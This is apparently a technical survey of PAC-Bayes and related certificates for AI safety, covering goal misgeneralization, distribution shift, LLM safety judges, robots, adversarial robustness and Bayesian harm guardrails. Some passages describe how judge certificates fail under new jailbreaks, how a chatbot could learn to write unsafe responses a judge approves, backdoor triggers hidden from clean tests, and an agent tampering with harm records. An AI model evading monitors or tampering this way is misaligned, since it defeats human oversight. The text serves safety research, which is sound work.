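|---|---|---|
| 1 | price 7, non-stop, night | price 4, one stop, night; price 8, one stop, day |
| 2 | price 8, non-stop, night | price 5, one stop, night; price 7, one stop, day |

The weights $(1,-5,2)$ also reproduce both choices, although they favour expensive flights at night.

To apply PAC-Bayes here, suppose $D$ produces only these two lists. Only the direction of the weight vector affects the bookings, so let the prior be uniform over directions. Let the posterior be the prior restricted to the directions that reproduce both choices. These make up about 19% of all directions, so the KL divergence is only 1.7 nats. With 60,000 examples and 95% confidence, the kl form gives a certificate of 0.02%. The certificate is correct, since every set of weights in the posterior has zero risk.

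About 78% of the posterior is on networks that give price a positive weight. So when the Gibbs predictor chooses between two non-stop daytime flights that differ only in price, it books the more expensive one about 78% of the time.

### Goal misgeneralization in trained networks

An agent can keep its skills in a new situation but use them for something other than the intended goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call this failure **goal misgeneralization**, and their paper *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* gave the first demonstrations of it in neural networks that learn by trial and error from rewards. One of their environments was CoinRun, a game in which the agent starts at the left end of a level and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent generally ignored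 it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles and enemies.

One could apply a risk bound here by treating each level as an example and a missed coin as a loss of 1. An agent that seeks the coin and an equally skilled agent that runs to the right have the same risk on the training levels.

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. They then put it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training rewards fit "go to yellow things" and "go to lines" equally well, so whether choosing the gem is a failure depends on what the designers wanted.

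In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made agents much less likely to run right instead of seeking the coin. A bound is less sensitive to this change, because on the mixed distribution the risk of an agent that always runs right is at most 2 percentage points higher than that of an equally skilled agent that seeks the coin. A certificate would therefore have to be below about 2% to rule out the first agent.

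Shah and colleagues varied only the length of the games on which they trained their agents. Each agent moved around a 14 by 14 grid with five apples, five monsters and five shields. It gained a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it without a shield. Some agents trained on games of 25 steps and others on games of 100 or 200 steps, and all were tested on 200 steps. Monsters were almost always present in the first 25 steps, so shields were valuable throughout a short game. In the longer games, agents often destroyed all the monsters. The agents trained on 25-step games then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, while those trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200.

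The short games contained evidence about the intended goal, since the agents sometimes ate apples and never received a reward for picking up a shield. But an agent that always preferred shields would have scored nearly as well.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

The same problem appears without rewards or anything like a goal. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline **underspecified** if it could return many predictors with similar risk on held-out data. They trained the same model several times, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, and held-out performance stayed the same. They then ran stress tests, which measured, for example, accuracy on a subgroup, on altered images, or on pairs of inputs that differ in one respect. In computer vision, medical imaging,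 language processing and prediction from health records, the results varied with the arbitrary choices.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from cases where a misleading feature really does improve predictions on the training distribution. Doctors had drawn ink marks around some skin lesions they judged cancerous, and a network trained on the images relied heavily on the marks. If the doctors knew things that the rest of the image doesn't show, the most accurate predictor on such images must use the ink. Choosing the network with the lowest risk would then select the undesirable one.

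*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares the usual training objective, maximizing average reward over a distribution of environments, with minimizing the agent's worst regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best possible reward in an environment. The paper proves that an agent that approximately maximizes the average can still pursue the wrong goal, because it loses little if the environments that separate the wrong goal from the intended one are rare. It also proves that this can't happen when the agent approximately minimizes its worst regret. In experiments on randomly generated grid worlds, training on the average led to misgeneralized goals. Existing regret-based methods were more robust, though they didn't always find the policy with the smallest worst regret.

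Risk is also an average, so a risk bound has the same weakness as the average-reward objective. Complete failure in one environment out of 1,000 adds only 0.1 percentage points to an agent's risk, but the agent's regret in that environment is the maximum possible. The regret guarantee also depends on the range of environments, because it doesn't cover any outside that range.

Developers can also deliberately train a model to behave differently when a trigger appears in its input. Tests on data without the trigger can't detect the difference.

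### Bounds for a different distribution

We might hope to extend the certificate to the distribution $D'$ that the network meets in deployment. When we have labelled examples from $D$ but only unlabelled inputs from $D'$, this problem is unsupervised domain adaptation.

Write $d_D(Q)$ for the rate at which two networks drawn from the posterior disagree on inputs from $D$, and $e_D(Q)$ for their expected tandem loss. With two classes, as in the bounds on majority votes,

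$$L_D(Q)=\tfrac12 d_D(Q)+e_D(Q).$$

Pascal Germain and his co-authors used this identity for a domain-adaptation bound in 2013. They tightened it in Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2017), *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation*, to

$$L_{D'}(Q)\le L_D(Q)+\tfrac12\big|d_{D'}(Q)-d_D(Q)\big|+\big|e_{D'}(Q)-e_D(Q)\big|.$$

To prove it, we write the identity for both distributions and subtract. An ordinary PAC-Bayes certificate bounds the first term. The second term involves no labels, and *PAC-Bayesian Theorems for Domain Adaptation with Specialization to Linear Classifiers* (2015) bounds it using the KL divergence and the disagreement measured on samples from both distributions.

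The last term contains $e_{D'}(Q)$, the rate at which two networks are both wrong in deployment, which can't be measured without labels from deployment. Suppose the Gibbs risk on $D$ is 3.4% and two networks disagree on 2% of inputs from $D$ and on 6% of inputs from $D'$. The first two terms add up to 5.4%. Both networks are wrong on 2.4% of inputs from $D$, but they could both be wrong on anywhere from 0 to 94% of inputs from $D'$, so the last term could be as large as 91.6 percentage points.

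No calculation from the same information can fill this gap. If we reverse every label in deployment, the inputs and the networks' outputs stay the same, but every correct answer becomes an error. Any method that doesn't see those labels gives the same result in both cases, even though a risk of 3% would become 97%. Germain and colleagues acknowledge that one can't estimate the term without labels, and in practice they assume that it is small and ignore it. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) makes the same point about the 2013 version.

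Their other bound, from 2016, replaces the unknown term with a measure of how much more common each labelled example is in deployment than in training:

$$L_{D'}(Q)\le\tfrac12 d_{D'}(Q)+\beta_q\,e_D(Q)^{1-1/q}+\eta,\qquad \beta_q=\left(\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\left(\frac{D'(x,y)}{D(x,y)}\right)^q\right]\right)^{1/q}.$$

As $q$ grows, $\beta_q$ approaches the largest ratio of an example's probability in deployment to its probability in training, and the exponent approaches 1. If no example is more than three times as common in deployment as in training, the bound for the numbers above is $3\%+3\times2.4\%=10.2\%$, plus $\eta$.

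The term $\eta$ accounts for examples that can occur in deployment but not in training. It is their probability in deployment multiplied by the highest risk that any available network has on them. For a flexible class of networks, that risk is close to 100%. If 5% of the images in deployment are crossed sevens and the training distribution contains none, $\eta$ is about 5 points, even if the networks make no mistakes on the training distribution.

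In general, one can't compute $\beta_q$ or $\eta$ without labels from deployment either, because they depend on how the labels change as well as the inputs. This is possible under **covariate shift**, where inputs become more or less common but the correct answer to each input stays the same. Germain and colleagues suggest estimating the densities of the two input distributions from unlabelled data, although this is hard for images.

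Covariate shift is often a reasonable assumption in cases of goal misgeneralization. In CoinRun, for example, the agent should collect the coin wherever it is. But training never includes a level with the coin in the middle. The CoinRun agent isn't a two-class predictor, but an analogous bound would have to include every such level in $\eta$. If all deployment levels were like this, the bound would be 100%.

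### Whether the prior can exclude bad networks

A defender of PAC-Bayes could reply that the bound also depends on a prior, and that the posterior must stay close to this prior for the bound to be tight. If the prior gives almost no probability to networks with bad goals, perhaps the posterior can't give them much either.

The change-of-measure formula from the proof of the PAC-Bayes theorem makes this reply precise. Let $A$ be the set of bad networks, and let the function $\phi$ in that formula equal $c$ on $A$ and 0 elsewhere. Then

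$$c\,Q(A)\le\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\big(1-P(A)+P(A)e^c\big).$$

Setting $c=\ln(1+1/P(A))$ makes the expression inside the logarithm equal to 2, so

$$Q(A)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln2}{\ln\big(1+1/P(A)\big)}.$$

This inequality holds with certainty, since it involves no data. But with a KL of 5,000 nats, as in the worked example and roughly as in Dziugaite and Roy's experiment, it guarantees that bad networks make up less than 1% of the posterior only if their prior probability $P(A)$ is below about $e^{-500{,}000}$. Every bad network would then take at least 90 kilobytes to describe in a code that matches the prior.

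A sharper inequality would barely help, because a posterior with a KL divergence of 5,000 nats can put 1% of its probability on bad networks. Suppose the set $A$ of bad networks has prior probability $P(A)=e^{-500{,}000}$. A posterior that draws from the prior restricted to $A$ with probability 1%, and from the rest of the prior otherwise, has a KL divergence of just under 5,000 nats.

A particular posterior may give $A$ far less probability than the inequality allows. The Gibbs posterior downweights networks only for their training errors, so two sets of networks with the same training error keep the ratio of their prior probabilities. If the prior gives networks with the intended goal 1,000 times as much probability as equally accurate networks with a bad goal, so does the posterior.

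This condition is much easier to meet than one involving $e^{-500{,}000}$, but checking it requires knowing the ratio. The ratio may also favour the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or depend on simpler features. A prior that favours simple networks could then give the proxy more probability than the intended goal. In the flight example, the prior gave equal probability to favouring and avoiding high prices, but 78% of the weights that fit the data favoured them.

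Shah and colleagues suggest keeping all the functions that fit the training data and asking a person whenever they disagree. This would work for the flights, because two sets of weights drawn from the posterior disagree about the price roughly a third of the time. It works less well for a narrow Gaussian around one trained network, whose members probably all share that network's goal. Shah and colleagues also warn that requiring unanimity may be too cautious, while the result of Bayesian averaging may depend heavily on the prior.

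With Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues' learned prior for the convolutional network, the KL divergence was under 10 nats, so the inequality requires a prior probability for $A$ of only about $e^{-1{,}070}$. But this prior is centred on a trained network. If training on the first half of the data produced a network that runs right instead of seeking the coin, the prior puts most of its probability on bad networks, and a small KL divergence keeps the posterior close to them.

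One could estimate $P(A)$ by drawing networks from the prior and testing each one. If none of 150,000 draws is bad, $P(A)$ is below 0.002% at 95% confidence. Even with a KL of 10 nats, the inequality then gives only an upper limit of about 99% on $Q(A)$. Drawing the 150,000 networks from the posterior would be much more efficient, because finding no bad ones would limit $Q(A)$ itself to 0.002% at the same confidence. Both approaches need a test that recognizes a bad network, and testing on inputs from $D$ won't work if the bad networks behave well on all of them.

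Even if $Q(A)$ is very small, the trained network or the mean network could still be in $A$.

### Whether safe networks are too rare to learn

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, uses PAC-Bayes to argue that learning can't produce a perfectly safe system. Yao assumes that the prior gives the set of perfectly safe networks a probability of zero, so any posterior with a finite KL divergence from the prior must do the same. Yao also assumes that every other network has a risk of catastrophe of at least some $\epsilon_{\min}>0$, so the average risk of the posterior is at least $\epsilon_{\min}$.

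This reasoning is valid, but its assumptions are doubtful. To show that safe networks have probability zero, Yao defines a ReLU network's safety margin as the distance between the inputs and the network's decision boundary, and calls the network safe if this margin is at least some fixed $\epsilon$. Yao argues that a small change to the weights can always make a safe network unsafe, and concludes that the set of safe networks has zero volume.

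This conclusion doesn't follow. The proof would have to show that almost all the neighbours of a safe network are unsafe, not just some of them. One of its premises is that the margin changes continuously with the weights, so if any network's margin is above $\epsilon$, the margins of all sufficiently close networks are too. These networks fill a small ball in weight space, and a Gaussian prior gives that ball a positive probability, which contradicts the proof's conclusion.

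Yao also reports a simulation of 50,000 random linear policies, in which 186 (0.372%) had a probability of causing harm below 1%. Yao presents this as support for the theorem, but a set with probability zero would have produced no such policies. The simulation doesn't directly refute the theorem, because it used a weaker definition of safety. Under that definition, a posterior restricted to the safe policies has a KL divergence from the prior of $\ln(1/0.00372)$, or 5.6 nats. PAC-Bayes bounds routinely allow for far rarer regions.

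The assumptions of a minimum risk and of zero probability are also hard to combine. If risk changes continuously with the weights, networks near a perfectly safe one have risks close to zero, so there is no positive minimum. Both assumptions can hold if only one exact numerical output counts as safe and any deviation counts as a catastrophe. Yao's definitions allow this, but few real harms work that way.

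A separate theorem in the paper counts behaviours instead of weights and assumes that exactly one function is safe. There are $2^{2^m}$ yes-or-no functions of $m$ bits, so for 10 bits the safe one makes up a fraction of about $10^{-308}$. Under a uniform prior, a posterior concentrated on this function has a KL of only 710 nats, about a seventh of the KL in Dziugaite and Roy's experiment. For 20 bits the KL is about 727,000 nats, which would make the bound vacuous with 60,000 examples.

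That growth depends on having a single safe function and a uniform prior over all functions. Usually many behaviours are acceptable. If nine out of ten possible answers to each of 1,000 prompts are harmless, the harmless functions make up a fraction $0.9^{1{,}000}$ of all functions, and restricting the prior to them gives a posterior with a KL divergence of about 105 nats. Random weights also don't produce all functions equally often. Yao's example of the safe function always outputs 0, and a network with a strongly negative output bias computes it for a wide range of its other weights.

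## Certificates whose loss is a safety failure

A certificate is most useful for safety when the loss counts the failure people worry about and the data come from the setting where the system will be used. A bound on the risk then bounds the rate of that failure. Researchers have computed bounds with this aim for language models that screen other models' outputs, for robots, and for image classifiers under attack.

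### Judges for language models

Developers often use a second language model, called a judge, to read a chatbot's responses and decide which ones to block. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, certify how often such a judge confuses safe and unsafe responses.

Their data distribution has two parts. A prompt $x$ comes from a prompt distribution, and a fixed generator $G$ answers it with a response $y$. The generator consists of the chatbot's weights, its system prompt and its decoding settings, which determine how it picks each word. People label each pair as safe or unsafe, and the labels define the correct answer $z(x,y)$. The judge $h$ has the risk

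$$L(h)=\Pr_{x,\;y\sim G(x)}\big[h(x,y)\ne z(x,y)\big].$$

The judge starts as a guard model already trained for this work. Lamb and colleagues use two versions of Llama Guard 3 and three of Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They freeze the guard model's weights and adapt it to the new labels with very few trainable numbers. In the smallest version of their method, LoRA-GT, each layer has one such number, which fixed random matrices turn into a change to all the layer's weight matrices. The largest Llama Guard has 32 layers, so it needs 32 numbers, each rounded to −1, 0 or 1 and stored in 2 bits. They share one 16-bit scale, so the whole adaptation takes 80 bits.

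The prior gives each possible judge a probability that roughly halves with every extra bit in its shortest possible description. Nobody can compute the length of that description, but the length of any actual description gives an upper bound on the KL divergence. The frozen guard model, the random matrices and the decompression program are the same for every judge, so they add nothing to the description.

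The posterior is a point mass on the judge that will be deployed. As with the compressed language models, each bit of the judge's description adds at most $\ln 2$ nats to the KL, as does each of the few bits that encode the description's length.

A Gibbs predictor with this posterior always draws the same judge, so the certificate applies to that one judge. As with the Occam bound, the guarantee covers every judge on the list at once. This lets developers train the judge however they like and choose among several settings afterwards, as long as the description includes a few bits to record the choice. The certificate doesn't cover the judge before rounding, so developers have to deploy the rounded version.

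The random seed, the choice of settings and the length code add perhaps 25 bits to the ten-byte adaptation. The KL is then about 73 nats, and the confidence term adds about 7. With 792 training examples and a training error of 15%, the kl form gives a certificate of 35%. Lamb and colleagues use a variant of Catoni's bound whose parameter they can choose after seeing the data, and it gives the same value.

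The table shows their results for the largest Qwen3Guard judge at 95% confidence. The last column gives the test error after ordinary low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains many more parameters.

| Benchmark | Source of the responses | Basis for the "unsafe" label | Training examples | Certificate | Test error | Test error with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | Ten open-weight models | Majority of five human annotators | 792 | 36.0% | 15.8% | 9.7% |
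| OpenAI Moderation | None, prompts only | Any of eight moderation flags | 1,344 | 26.5% | 14.3% | 10.7% |
| Aegis 2.0 | Mistral-7B | Unsafe label on the prompt or the response | 28,984 | 17.8% | 15.1% | 11.2% |
| BeaverTails | Alpaca-7B | Unsafe label on the response | 300,567 | 16.9% | 16.2% | 14.1% |

For the other four judges, the certificates ranged from 36.1% to 39.5% on Egida and from 17.4% to 22.6% on BeaverTails. Every certificate for ordinary LoRA was vacuous, even on BeaverTails, because its descriptions took 0.8 million to 28 million bits.

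Lamb and colleagues see the main benefit of their method on small datasets, where every labelled example is valuable, because it holds none back. But some of the certificates there are more than twice the test error, and a held-out test gives a tighter bound. The LoRA judge made 19 errors on the 196 Egida test pairs. Even after a correction for picking the best of six LoRA settings on those pairs, the binomial bound on its error rate is about 16%. That is less than half the 36.0% certificate, which applies to a less accurate judge. In their own comparison, a validation bound became tighter than the PAC-Bayes certificate once they held out about 10% of the training examples on the two small benchmarks, and about 1% on Aegis.

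The loss also counts a false alarm and a missed harm equally. As in the earlier example of cancer scans, a judge that misses every unsafe response can still have a low bound if unsafe responses are rare enough. One could instead compute the bound on the unsafe pairs alone. If half of the 792 pairs were unsafe and the ten-byte judge missed 15% of those, the upper bound on its rate of missed harms would be about 45%.

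Lamb and colleagues also certify the Brier risk, the average squared difference between the judge's predicted probability and the correct answer of 0 or 1. This matters to developers who block a response only when the judge's probability is above some threshold. A judge that always answers 50% has a Brier risk of 25%. All five Brier certificates on Egida exceeded that, at 30.7% to 33.7%, so they are vacuous by this stricter standard. On BeaverTails they were between 12.9% and 16.0%.

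### What has to stay the same

The guarantee requires the generator's weights, decoding settings and system prompt, as well as the prompt distribution, to stay the same between certification and deployment. Changing any of them changes the distribution of prompt-response pairs, so the training pairs are no longer a sample from the distribution the judge is used on, and the proof doesn't apply.

For a loss between 0 and 1, the risk can rise by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of pairs. For long responses this limit is almost useless. If a new version of the chatbot changes the distribution of each next token by 2 percentage points, the limit for a response of 200 tokens is about 98 points. The bounds for distribution shift in the previous section don't help without labels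 from deployment.

The generator may be a mixture of models, as in Egida, but the certificate then covers only the mixture. If each of the ten models wrote a tenth of the responses, a 36% certificate could hold even if the judge were wrong about every response from three of them.

The theorem can cover adversarial prompts if they appear in the training sample at the same rate as in use. Egida consists of jailbreak attempts, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. But a new kind of jailbreak that spreads after certification changes the prompt distribution, so the certificate no longer applies. The certificate also stops applying if developers train the chatbot further on the judge's verdicts, which could teach it to write unsafe responses that the judge approves.

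Lamb and colleagues suggest computing a new certificate after any such change, which takes one pass over a fresh labelled sample. But if the judge stays the same, the fresh sample is a test set, and the complexity term is unnecessary. With 792 new pairs and an error rate of 15%, the binomial bound is about 17%, compared with 35% for the PAC-Bayes certificate.

The guarantee also requires that the guard model was not trained on the examples used for the certificate, because the guard model is part of the prior. All four benchmarks are public, so they could have been in the guard models' training data, though Lamb and colleagues write that they are not aware of any overlap.

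### Robots in new environments

A robot's action affects what its sensors register a moment later, so the moments of a single run are strongly dependent, and a bound for independent examples can't treat each moment as an example. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) avoids this problem by treating a whole environment as one example. An environment $E$ can be a field of obstacles, an object to grasp or a pattern of wind gusts.

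A policy $\pi$ is a rule that turns sensor readings into actions. Running it in an environment for a fixed time gives a cost $C(\pi;E)$ between 0 and 1, and the risk of a distribution $Q$ over policies is its average cost in new environments,

$$L(Q)=\mathbb{E}_{E}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim Q}\big[C(\pi;E)\big].$$

The usual theorem applies with the cost in place of the loss and environments in place of images. Only the environments have to be independent of each other. The robot's dynamics and sensors can be arbitrarily complicated, provided one can run any policy in the training environments and compute its cost.

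In one experiment, a simulated ground robot with a depth sensor learned to avoid obstacles in 1,000 training environments. Its certificate guarantees an average collision rate of at most 12.1% in new environments from the same distribution. Even if the policies had no collisions in training, a bound this low requires a KL divergence of at most about 120 nats, far less than the thousands for Dziugaite and Roy's image classifiers.

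Choosing among a short list of policies keeps the KL that low. With a uniform prior over 50 policies, for example, the KL is at most $\ln 50$, or 3.9 nats, for any posterior. Majumdar and colleagues find the best posterior for such a list by convex optimization, which always reaches the global optimum. For neural-network policies they use gradient descent. Their policies for a simulated robot arm, trained this way on 2,000 objects, have a guaranteed average success rate of 70.6% on new objects.

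These certificates apply to a distribution over policies, so a user who wants the guarantee has to draw a fresh policy for each new environment. A guarantee for a single policy requires one of the derandomization arguments. The designers write the cost function and a simulator computes it, so no human labels the failures.

The certificate is therefore relevant to the real world only to the extent that the simulator resembles it. Majumdar and colleagues used 1,000 simulated environments to guarantee a collision-free rate of at least 88.6% for a drone with a simulated depth sensor. They then flew the real drone in 20 new environments, and it succeeded in 18. That is consistent with the guarantee, but 20 flights alone show only that the success rate is at least about 72%, with 95% confidence. An extension of their method covers test environments drawn from a different distribution than the training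 environments.

### Predicting what an agent will earn

In *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates*, Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues (2025) also study simulated robots, but they certify something else. An actor-critic agent has an actor network that picks actions and one or more critic networks that estimate future reward. After training, Tasdighi and colleagues freeze the actor and run it for 100 episodes. At each state they compute the discounted return, which is the total reward from then on, with each reward reduced by 1% for every step of delay.

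They then train a new network, with a Gaussian distribution over its weights, to predict this return from the state, using squared error as the loss. The certificate bounds the average squared error of predictors drawn from that distribution. The frozen actor is a single network, but it only generates the data. The labels come from the simulator's reward function.

With only 100 episodes, the choice of prior matters a great deal. Tasdighi and colleagues use a recursive bound that Yi-Shan Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024. They split the episodes into six groups of 3, 4, 6, 12, 25 and 50, and train a distribution $Q_t$ after each group, using the previous one as its prior. The risk of each distribution splits into two parts,

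$$L(Q_t)=\Big[L(Q_t)-\tfrac12L(Q_{t-1})\Big]+\tfrac12L(Q_{t-1}).$$

A PAC-Bayes bound on the current group and all later ones bounds the bracketed term, and the previous step has already bounded the last term. Because of the factor of one half, the loose bounds from the earliest, smallest groups contribute little to the final certificate.

The tests used five simulated walking robots, with policies from three stages of training. They compared the certificates, which hold with at least 96.5% confidence, with the prediction error in 100 further episodes. For the least trained policies of Hopper, a one-legged robot, the correlation between certificate and test error was 0.4 with a prior that ignored the data and 0.65 with the six-step recursion. For better-trained policies, the correlation with the recursion was above 0.9 for almost all the robots. On a humanoid robot, the recursive certificates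 were about as tight as non-recursive ones with twice as much data.

The paper presents these certificates as a way to quantify the risk that a robot malfunctions, but a low prediction error doesn't mean the robot works. If a robot fell over at the first step of every episode, its return would be easy to predict, and the certificate could be excellent.

The certificate does limit the average return indirectly. By Jensen's inequality, the gap between the average predicted return and the average actual return is at most the square root of the average squared error. If returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and the certificate is 0.04, the two averages differ by at most 0.2. Counting falls would be a simpler way to bound a malfunction such as falling. If a frozen actor doesn't fall in 100 independent episodes, then with 95% confidence that actor itself falls in at most 3.0% of episodes.

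The certificates may also be too low. The theorem assumes independent examples, but successive states in an episode are nearly identical. Tasdighi and colleagues keep only every third or fifth state, which reduces the dependence without removing it. A bound that counts 200 states from each of 100 episodes uses a sample size of 20,000, although only the 100 episodes are independent. Majumdar and colleagues avoid this problem by using a whole environment as each example.

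### The worst input nearby

An attacker can often make an image classifier fail by changing an image too slightly for a person to notice. Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues (2024) count such failures in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks* by replacing the loss at an image with the highest loss at any image within a distance $R$ of it. The risk is still an average over images from $D$, but an image now counts as a failure if any attack within that distance succeeds. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 1 lets an attacker turn one black pixel white, or change all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.036 each.

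For a deep network, nobody can search all the nearby images, so the training error under this loss is not computable. Mustafa and colleagues get around this with **randomized smoothing**, an existing technique for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved a tight guarantee in 2019. The smoothed network adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the image many times and gives the most common answer. If the original network gives that answer with probability at least $p>\frac12$ under the noise, the smoothed answer can't change within a distance of

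$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of a Gaussian. With $\sigma=0.5$, a distance of 0.5 requires $p$ to be at least 84%, and a distance of 1 requires 98%.

They therefore use a stricter loss, which counts an image as a failure if the smoothed answer is wrong or if this formula can't guarantee the distance $R$. The stricter loss is never lower than the loss under attack, and sampling is enough to estimate it. It lies between 0 and 1, so the PAC-Bayes theorem applies to it with the same proof.

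The certificate covers a distribution over weights, and each draw from it is a smoothed network. To answer one query, the predictor draws weights once and averages over many noisy copies of the input. The labels are the ordinary MNIST and CIFAR-10 class labels, and the calculation itself determines whether an attack could succeed. A disintegrated bound could instead cover a single smoothed network that is drawn and kept, since those bounds also need only a loss between 0 and 1.

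For CIFAR-10, Mustafa and colleagues trained a network with 41 million weights, using 70% of the images to learn the prior and the other 15,000 images for the bound. They drew 300 sets of weights and tested each on about 10,000 noisy copies of each of those 15,000 images, which took about 45 billion runs of the network. Training and certification took about 30 hours on eight GPUs. The certificates were nonvacuous on both datasets and only slightly higher than the failure rate on test images. With a prior that ignored the data, the CIFAR-10 networks did no better than guessing.

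The choice of $\sigma$ limits which attacks the method can cover. Reducing it from 0.5 to 0.25 improved the certificates for weak attacks, but they collapsed for distances of 0.7 or more. This is partly due to sampling. Even if all 10,000 noisy copies give the same answer, they only show that $p$ is at least about 99.93% at the confidence level used, so the certified distance is at most 0.8 when $\sigma$ is 0.25.

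The published certificates may be too low because of an error in the allowance for sampling only 300 networks. The formula in the body of the paper divides this allowance by the number of images, while the appendix correctly divides it by the number of networks. For a measured failure rate of 30% on 15,000 images, the formula in the body gives about 31% and the one in the appendix gives 39%, before the KL term is added. The reported certificates are only slightly higher than the test results, so the calculation may well have used the formula in the body.

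For one network and one image, smoothing guarantees with high confidence that no change to the image smaller than the certified distance alters the answer. The answer may still be wrong. The guarantee covers only small changes to the pixels, and a photograph of the same object from another angle is usually much further away than the certified distance.

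## Networks trained to do Bayesian inference

Bounding the probability that a particular action causes harm requires assumptions about how the world works. Bayesian inference expresses these assumptions as a prior over theories of the world, so data from other situations can inform the prediction for this one.

In 2025 Yoshua Bengio and co-authors proposed Scientist AI, a system built on this idea, in which a neural network answers questions with probabilities close to those that exact Bayesian reasoning would give. It can act as a guardrail for another AI system by blocking an action when the predicted probability of harm is too high. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how the network should learn. A preprocessing step turns each source into statements that are true or false. If a website claims that the Earth is flat,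 the dataset records that the website made the claim. Whether the Earth is flat becomes an unobserved variable, and the network estimates its probability. The aim is for the network to predict what is true rather than imitate what people say.

An **inference network** is a network that outputs approximate Bayesian answers in a single forward pass. Exact inference would require summing over all theories for every query.

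### Two distributions

Suppose a coin has landed heads seven times in ten throws. One hypothesis is that it is fair, and another is that it lands heads 80% of the time. If both start with equal probability, Bayes' rule gives the first a probability of 37% and the second 63% after these throws, so the next throw lands heads with probability 69%. An inference network that has learned this calculation outputs 69%. This probability reflects uncertainty about the coin, not about the network's weights. A PAC-Bayes bound for this network would involve a separate distribution over its weights.

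| | Distribution over theories | Distribution over weights |
|---|---|---|
| One draw | A theory, such as "the coin is fair" | A complete inference network |
| Prior | Must give the true theory positive probability | Any distribution that doesn't depend on the data used for the bound |
| Posterior | Follows from Bayes' rule | Any distribution, chosen after seeing the data |
| After training | Often still spread over many theories | Usually a single point |

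A network can represent great uncertainty about the world while the distribution over its own weights is a point mass, which has infinite KL divergence from a continuous prior.

### A bound on harm for one action

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) bounds the probability of harm using the exact posterior over theories. Harm is a yes-or-no event $H$, and each theory $\tau$ assigns it a probability in every context $x$, such as a situation together with a proposed action. The relevant probability is the one under the true theory $\tau^*$, which is unknown. Averaging over the posterior can underestimate it, since most of the posterior probability may lie on theories that wrongly predict no harm.

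Their first bound uses a theory that is both plausible and pessimistic. Given data $D$, let $\tilde\tau$ be the theory that maximizes the product

$$P(\tau\mid D)\,P(H=1\mid x,\tau).$$

If the data are i.i.d. and there are enough of them, then

$$P(H=1\mid x,\tau^*)\le P(H=1\mid x,\tilde\tau).$$

By definition, the product for $\tilde\tau$ is at least as large as the product for $\tau^*$. With enough data, $\tau^*$ has the highest posterior probability, so $\tilde\tau$ must predict at least as much harm as $\tau^*$ for its product to be as large.

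This guarantee is per-query and covers contexts that never occurred in the data. Distribution-free per-query guarantees are impossible, so this one assumes that the truth is on a given list of theories. The list must be countable, its theories must be distinct, and the prior must give the true theory positive probability.

"Enough data" means more data than a threshold that nobody can compute, because it depends on the true theory and on the luck of the sample. Suppose the true theory still has a posterior probability of only 5% and predicts harm with probability 50%, while a rival has a posterior probability of 95% and predicts harm with probability 3%. The products are 0.025 and 0.0285, so the method picks the rival and reports a 3% chance of harm. If the true theory's posterior probability had reached 30%, the method would have picked it. Past the threshold in the proof, the true theory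 is the most plausible one, and its prediction would be exact. The search for a pessimistic theory therefore helps most before that point, where the theorem doesn't apply.

A second bound drops the i.i.d. assumption and holds at all times. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior probability of the true theory never falls below $\delta$ times the theory's prior probability, however long the stream of data. The bound uses a shortlist of theories ranked by posterior probability. A theory is on the shortlist if its probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the total for itself and all the theories ranked above it. If $\alpha<\delta P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true theory is always on the shortlist, and the highest harm probability given by any theory on it is an upper bound on the true one in every context.

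Choosing $\alpha$ requires a lower limit on the prior probability of the true theory. If that theory takes 1,000 bits to describe, its prior probability might be $2^{-1{,}000}$, and for $\delta=5\%$, $\alpha$ must be below about $2^{-1{,}004}$. The shortlist then includes theories such as one that matches the true theory except that a particular untried action causes a catastrophe. No data can distinguish the two until someone tries the action. If the exception takes 100 extra bits to describe, the false theory is $2^{-100}$ times as probable as the true one, easily enough to stay on the shortlist. The upper bound on harm for that action is then close to 100%. The same is true of almost any untried action, so a guardrail that meets the theorem's condition might block nearly everything. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem, and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless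 behaviour.

The long shortlist helps when an agent might tamper with the process that records data about harm. A theory in which $H$ means "harm occurred" and one in which it means "someone recorded harm" fit the data equally well until the recording fails. With a small enough $\alpha$, both are likely to be on the shortlist. If the true theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail could then block the first attempt at tampering.

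Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds on a game with ten possible actions. Ten features describe each action, and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features raise its average reward. A reward above a fixed level triggers an explosion that ends the game, so the most rewarding actions are also the most dangerous. There are 1,024 possible lists, so the exact posterior is easy to compute. In 10,000 games of up to 25 actions, each guardrail blocked actions whose estimated probability of an explosion exceeded a limit.

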